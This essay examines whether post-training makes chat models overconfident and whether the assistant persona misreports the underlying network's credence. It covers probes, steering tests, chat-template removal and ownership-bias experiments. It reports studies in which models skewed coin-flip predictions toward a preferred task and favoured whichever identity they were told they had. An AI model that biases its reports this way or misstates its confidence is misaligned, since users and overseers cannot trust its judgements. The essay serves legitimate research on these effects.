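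Training identical probes on the base and chat versions of one model would help show whether the estimate survives, provided that researchers set each probe's scale on one set of questions and tested it on another. If both probes gave about 60% where the chat model's output was 95%, post-training would have preserved the information behind the 60% estimate. That still wouldn't show that the chat model uses the information.

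### What a causal test would need

To show that a model uses an internal estimate of whether its answer is right, researchers have to change the supposed estimate and see what else changes. Two recent methods have some of the parts needed for this test. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) combines probes for accuracy with steering vectors, which are added to the hidden states to raise or lower the confidence a model states. Such a vector could make the model sound surer without changing any estimate of whether it is right, so the test would have to steer along the direction found by the accuracy probe. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) trains probes to detect confident but wrong answers just before the model states its confidence, then intervenes in later layers according to the probe's score. The researchers added this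 link between the probe and the later layers, so it could improve calibration even if the model had never used the signal itself.

The steering experiment by Du and colleagues comes closer, because shifting the hidden states along a direction they found changed the model's judgements. But the model only had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", so pushing it towards one of those words would have had much the same effect as changing its belief.

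In a stronger test, researchers would first fix the scale of the estimate on one set of questions, then change the estimate on new ones and check behaviour that ought to depend on a credence. If they raised the estimate for Jupiter from 0.6 to 0.8, the price the model accepts for the $100 ticket should rise from about $60 to about $80, and the model should become less willing to accept a related claim, such as that Saturn has the shortest day. They would also check whether the model looks the answer up when it can. Pushing the hidden states equally far in a random direction, or in one that only makes the model sound surer, shouldn't produce the same pattern.

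To support the distortion reading, researchers would also have to find a part of the chat network that raises the answer probability from 60% to 95%, switch it off, and see the probability return to about 60% while the ticket price stayed the same. If the price was already $95 beforehand, the chat model would be acting on the higher number, and there would be little reason to call 60% its credence.

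## Does the assistant persona misreport what the model believes?

The evidence that the persona misreports what the model believes is weak. Chat models stay overconfident when researchers remove the chat format. Changing the speaker makes a large difference in some experiments, but those experiments measure how a model rates an answer that someone has already given, not the confidence it has before answering, such as the 95% it puts on Jupiter. It is also unclear what would count as a misreport, because the claim that the persona distorts a model's confidence could mean at least three things.

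### Three claims about the persona

The loss of calibration could mean that the assistant is a speaker who sounds surer than the model is. On this speaker claim, the network has a credence of 0.6 in the answer "Jupiter" but plays a confident part, like a doctor who thinks a diagnosis is 60% likely and tells the patient it's certain. Weakening the assistant persona should then make the 0.6 measurable again.

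On one view, which could be called the character claim, the assistant has its own credences, and they are badly calibrated. It really is 95% sure of Jupiter. The same network could produce a different character with different credences, so weakening the assistant would reveal the replacement's credence, which needn't be 60%.

Post-training may instead have changed the model's only credence, from 0.6 to 0.95. If so, the network has no better estimate than the one the assistant expresses, and the expressed confidence should be similar whether the assistant or somebody else is speaking.

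The best-known current statement of the character view is *The Persona Selection Model*, by three Anthropic researchers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as readers attribute beliefs to characters in a novel. Other recent work starts from a similar picture. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters, and its assistant took on traits of characters it resembled. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the usual assistant as a random mix of personas inherited from pretraining, and tries to replace that mix by writing one well-defined persona into the pretraining text.

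Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no goals of its own. The speaker claim requires the network to have at least some belief of its own, such as one about Jupiter. If the network is just like an operating system, it has no beliefs for the assistant to misreport.

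In their example, a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. Similarly, an author who thinks Jupiter is 60% likely to be the right answer can write a character who is 95% sure of it. The 95% misreports the author's belief only if the character is supposed to speak for the author. So even if researchers found a 60% estimate in the network beside the assistant's 95%, anyone defending the speaker claim would still need a reason to think the assistant speaks for the network.

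### Taking away the chat template

The easiest way to weaken the persona is to remove the chat template. In the six-pair comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, post-training and the template together raised the average ECE by 15.8 percentage points, and removing the template reversed only 2.7 of those points, about a sixth.

The template mattered even less when the researchers showed the models an answer and measured the probability they assigned to "true". The average ECE was 0.096 for the base models, 0.272 for the chat models without the template and 0.288 with it. The template improved the chat model's calibration in three of the six pairs. Taken at face value, these results favour the single-credence claim.

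The obvious objection is that a chat model may keep playing the assistant without the chat template. Post-training changes the same parameters the model uses for every other kind of text, and a prompt that contains a question and ends in "Answer:" resembles what an assistant is trained to handle.

Marks and colleagues give evidence on both sides. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request, without chat formatting, for a poem about cats, it treated the request as a line in a programmer's notebook file and continued the file instead of writing a poem, as a base model might. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's side of a conversation. The user was about to flip a coin to decide whether the model would work out a dice probability (heads) or write a program to help poison a city's water supply (tails). The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions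 of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

The coin test is especially relevant because we know that a fair coin lands heads half the time, regardless of what Claude would prefer to do next. The base model got this probability right, but post-training made it less accurate, even in text attributed to the user. Either the assistant's preferences affect the network's predictions of what other speakers say, or training changed its predictions more generally. In both cases, the effects of training an assistant remain when the assistant's turn is removed.

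The template test is therefore weak, and the failure to recover much calibration doesn't refute the speaker claim. But this defense allows that the persona may be active in any text where a chat model is overconfident, so the persona's presence no longer predicts where overconfidence will appear. Anyone defending the claim must also explain why a base model became overconfident after He and colleagues trained it to label duplicate questions, since nothing in that training described an assistant.

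A stronger test would weaken the persona by changing the model's hidden states. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in these states that they call the Assistant Axis. Pushing a model away from the assistant's end of this axis seems to make it stop identifying itself as an AI assistant. Researchers could increase the push gradually and measure answer probabilities on exam questions at each step. If the chat model's 95% fell to around 60%, and its confidence on other questions also fell to match its accuracy, that would be good evidence for the speaker claim. Researchers would also need to try an equally large push in a random direction as a control, because any disturbance to a network might flatten its probabilities.

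Testing the character claim requires a different experiment, in which several characters share one network. *Open Character Training* (2025) nearly provides what is needed. It trained 11 personas into chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8B), Qwen 2.5 (7B) and Gemma 3 (4B), using a handwritten constitution for each persona, followed by DPO and supervised fine-tuning. Because all 11 personas had the same type of training, differences in their calibration would be hard to attribute to it. If credences belong to characters, a cautious character should be less confident that the answer is Jupiter than a boastful one. If all 11 gave Jupiter a probability of 95% and differed only in tone, the single-credence claim would be more plausible.

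### The same answer in another mouth

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then varied who had given the answer. They showed each chat model an MMLU question with one of its four options as the answer. In one version, the option appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, and the user then asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct. In the other, the user gave both the question and the answer in a single message and asked about "the answer". They repeated this for all four options of every question.

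The test used the same three measures of confidence as the earlier one: the probability of "true", a stated percentage, and a phrase converted to a number. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn.

| Model | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
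| Qwen3 (4B) | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

All 18 differences are positive and statistically significant, but they vary greatly in size. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The gap also appeared on mathematics problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, so it isn't limited to multiple-choice questions.

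Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking the model for its confidence. This lowered the average ECE by 9.8 points for the probability of "true", 17.9 for percentages and 26.1 for phrases. The result seems to support the speaker claim, because the same network gives better-calibrated confidence when the answer is attributed to the user.

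Most of the improvement comes from a general drop in confidence. Three of every four answers in this test are wrong, so confidence should average 25%, or total 100% across the four options. When the answer came from the assistant, the models' confidences in the four options totaled between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the measure. When it came from the user, the totals were still between 135% and 243%. Lowering confidence in every answer helps a model that starts so far too high. For percentages and phrases, ECE fell by almost exactly as much as average confidence did (17.9 against 18.1 points, and 26.1 against 26.8).

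Even after the repair, these numbers hold little information, as their Brier scores show (lower is better). Giving every option 25% would score 0.1875. With the answers in the user's message, the chat models averaged 0.208 for the probability of "true", 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases. Only the phrases scored better than uniform guessing, by a small margin.

Llama 3.1 (70B) is the exception that supports the speaker claim. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, the model's probability of "true" had an ECE of 0.113 and a Brier score of 0.183. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered these to 0.022 and 0.116, close to the base model's 0.027 and 0.099. This model's judgement of other people's answers therefore stayed nearly calibrated after post-training. In Gemma 3 (4B), the same change lowered the ECE from 0.65 to 0.40, still far above the base model's 0.02.

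### Distortion, consistency or a habit of dialogue

The assistant rates the answer in both versions of the experiment. If it exaggerated every credence it reported, it should have exaggerated just as much when the answer came from the user. So a persona that sounds sure about everything can't explain the ownership gap, and a persona could only explain it by standing by what it has said.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model stays consistent with what it has said. They asked Google's Gemma 3 (12B) to choose between two possible latitudes for each of several cities. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered, or gave it no advice, and asked for a final answer. In half of the cases the model could see its first answer, and in the rest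 they had replaced that answer with "xx". A language model has no memory of a conversation beyond the text in front of it, so this erased the first answer completely, which nobody could do with a human subject.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The researchers had first fitted a temperature of 3.3 to make the model's confidence match its accuracy. When there was no advice, Gemma's confidence in its first choice stayed the same on average if the choice was hidden, but was 21 points too high if it was visible, even though seeing the choice gave Gemma no new information about latitudes.

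Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer without processing the question again. They used a task that the model always got right, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma then switched away from the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its own, so it must have been processing the question again.

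In a more telling control, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma switched 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). If it had treated an earlier answer as evidence about latitudes, an answer from an equally capable model should also have made it less likely to switch. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself.

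This fits the result of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. They suggest that a model trusts its own answer because it wouldn't have given that answer without being confident, but they put all four options in the assistant's turn, including those the model would never have chosen. The answer's position in the text and the word "your" raised the model's confidence, not its having produced the answer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) also shows how much a label can affect a model's judgements. The researchers told GPT-4o and Gemini which model they were, sometimes falsely, and asked them to evaluate job candidates or software associated with one company or another. In 20 of 24 tests, the models favoured whichever was aligned with the identity they had been given.

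The character claim naturally explains the effect of placement. A character who has just answered "Mars" presumably believes it, so a network that predicts this character should predict high confidence in Mars. If the assistant has answered "Saturn" in a separate conversation, the network should predict high confidence in Saturn. The confidences that add up to an absurd 200% or 300% would then belong to four assistants with different opinions, each of whom could be consistent. But on this defense, an experimenter can create the assistant's credence by typing one letter into the transcript, and that credence is no evidence of what the network had learned about planets.

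The gap might also be a habit of dialogue that has little to do with the assistant. People who give an answer and are asked whether they're sure usually say yes. People who hand someone else an answer and ask whether it's right often have their doubts. A network that had learned these patterns would produce the gap for any two speakers. The change from "your answer" to "the answer" adds to the difficulty, because either the position or the wording could be responsible. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that a model inclined to flatter users would have trusted the user's answer more. Since the user in their prompt never claims to believe the answer, there was little to flatter.)

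To separate these explanations, one could run the experiment on a base model, using a transcript of two people talking, and vary the position and the wording independently. A gap of similar size would show that the network had learned it from ordinary conversation. A gap found only in chat models, and only for the assistant's turn, would point to the persona. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't try the swap on their base models.

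Whatever the right explanation is, it leaves the original problem almost entirely unexplained. When an experimenter reads the probability of the letter B straight after "Answer:", it is already 95%, although the assistant hasn't yet said anything to be consistent with. An ownership bias may well explain why a chat model sticks to "Jupiter" after giving that answer, but not why it was so likely to answer "Jupiter" to begin with.

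### Confidence in words

Early evidence suggested that the assistant persona distorts a model's stated confidence less than its answer probabilities, even though a misreport would most naturally appear in what the model says. *Just Ask for Calibration* compared the two measures in five chat models from 2023, using open questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. The researchers asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. They estimated the answer probability separately by sampling ten replies and counting how many agreed.

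GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than its answer probabilities on all three datasets. The ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for answer probabilities on TriviaQA, 0.201 and 0.219 on SciQ, and 0.350 and 0.445 on TruthfulQA. ChatGPT's stated confidence also had a lower ECE on all three. With stated confidence, Claude 2's ECE was lower on TruthfulQA, slightly lower on TriviaQA, and slightly higher on SciQ, while Claude 1's was higher on SciQ and slightly higher on TruthfulQA. Llama 2's chat model had lower ECEs with stated confidence, but on two of the three datasets its stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

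How the researchers asked mattered as much as the choice between numbers and words. When they asked GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each, the ECE of its top guess on SciQ fell from 0.201 to 0.056. Psychologists have found that people also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. If the model had a fixed habit of exaggerating, asking for more guesses shouldn't improve its calibration so much.

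Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found that post-training makes stated confidence less calibrated. The average ECE of stated percentages was 0.39 in their base models and 0.61 in the chat models with the template. This can't conflict with *Just Ask for Calibration*, which never tested stated confidence in base models. *Just Ask for Calibration* also scored only the model's best guess, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored every option. On four-option questions, a model that always writes "80%" and gets 70% of its answers right is off by 10 points if it rates only its own answers, but by 55 if it rates every option, because only 25% of the options are correct. The earlier study also relied mainly on large closed models, while the later one used open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

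Even the answer probabilities in the earlier study differ slightly from the usual ones. The researchers estimated them from ten samples, so confidence could only be a multiple of 10%. For the Claude models, they also kept a default setting that discards less likely continuations. This makes repeated answers agree more often, so the model looks more confident than it is.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the base and chat versions of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They treated the option each model assigned the highest probability as its answer, then asked for the probability that "the selected answer" was correct, without saying who had selected it. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, MMLU and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

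Stated confidence was higher in the chat model than in the base model in all nine comparisons. The ECE of stated confidence fell in six of them, while the ECE of the answer probabilities rose in all nine. The results for Llama 3.1 (8B) show how higher confidence can be better calibrated. Each cell gives the base model's result first, then the chat model's.

| Test | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) | ECE of stated confidence (%) |
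|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 24.0 → 15.9 |
| MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 16.6 → 23.7 |

The base model's stated confidence averaged near 50% on every test, and the chat model's averaged near 91%, which is closer to the truth on the easy questions but further from it on the hard ones. Neither model adjusted its average to the difficulty of the test, so the chat model's better ECE on ARC-Easy comes more from its usual figure happening to suit an easy test than from better estimates. This also removes most of the conflict with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. A rise from about 50% to about 91% brings a model closer to its accuracy when it rates answers it selected, which are mostly right, but takes it further away when it rates a full set of options, only a quarter of which are right.

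Preference training could well explain why the assistant states high confidence, since reward models favour replies with high confidence scores. But the persona misreports the model's belief only if it states more confidence than some better estimate supports, and base models complicate that comparison. The base version of Qwen2.5 (7B) answered 85.2% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly and stated an average confidence of 27.4%, although the expected calibration error of its answer probabilities was only 1.6%. Its stated confidence was far from its probabilities before any assistant training, so a gap between the two is not evidence of a persona.

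### Which output speaks for the persona?

In the chat models that Proskurina and colleagues tested, the assistant's stated confidence is sometimes higher than the answer probabilities and sometimes lower. It should be consistently higher if the assistant were overselling a more modest estimate in those probabilities. On MMLU, adding the ECE of the answer probabilities to the accuracy gives a rough average confidence, provided that the errors are all overconfidence. This average is about 74% for Llama, compared with a stated confidence of 92%, and about 93% for Qwen, compared with a stated 69%. If the answer probability is the model's belief, then Llama's assistant overstates the model's confidence and Qwen's understates it.

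When the network gives "B" a probability of 95%, the assistant writes only "B" and does not state the probability. On the view of Marks and colleagues, the 95% would be the network's prediction that the assistant will answer "B", which depends on how reliably this character gives that answer. The character could give it reliably without being confident in it, like an exam student who always marks Jupiter but thinks it only 60% likely to be correct. Calling the 95% the assistant's overconfidence then confuses a prediction about the assistant with one of its opinions.

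The percentage the assistant writes is a better candidate for a report of its belief, because it is at least an assertion about how likely its answer is to be correct. But Llama writes about 91% on tests of very different difficulty, so the percentage is weak evidence of what the assistant believes.

The probability of "true" lies between the two. It measures how readily the assistant would endorse an answer, which is similar to the rule for measuring credence that Hofweber and colleagues proposed. It was also the best calibrated of the three measures that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used in the assistant's turn. But it too rose, by an average of 15.8 points, when the answer moved from the user's message to the assistant's. An experimenter using it would therefore have to decide which position shows what the assistant thinks. The error is lower in the user's message, but choosing that position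 for this reason assumes that the assistant's real credences are the calibrated ones, which is what the speaker claim was meant to establish.

A fairer test for the assistant's credence would use a single conversation in which the model answers once, states its confidence, judges the rival answers and decides how much to pay for the $100 ticket on Jupiter. If it wrote "95%", gave Saturn almost no chance and was willing to pay $90, there would be some reason to say that the assistant was 95% sure, however badly calibrated it was. If it refused to pay more than $60 after writing "95%", its stated confidence would not match its choices, and that could be called a misreport.
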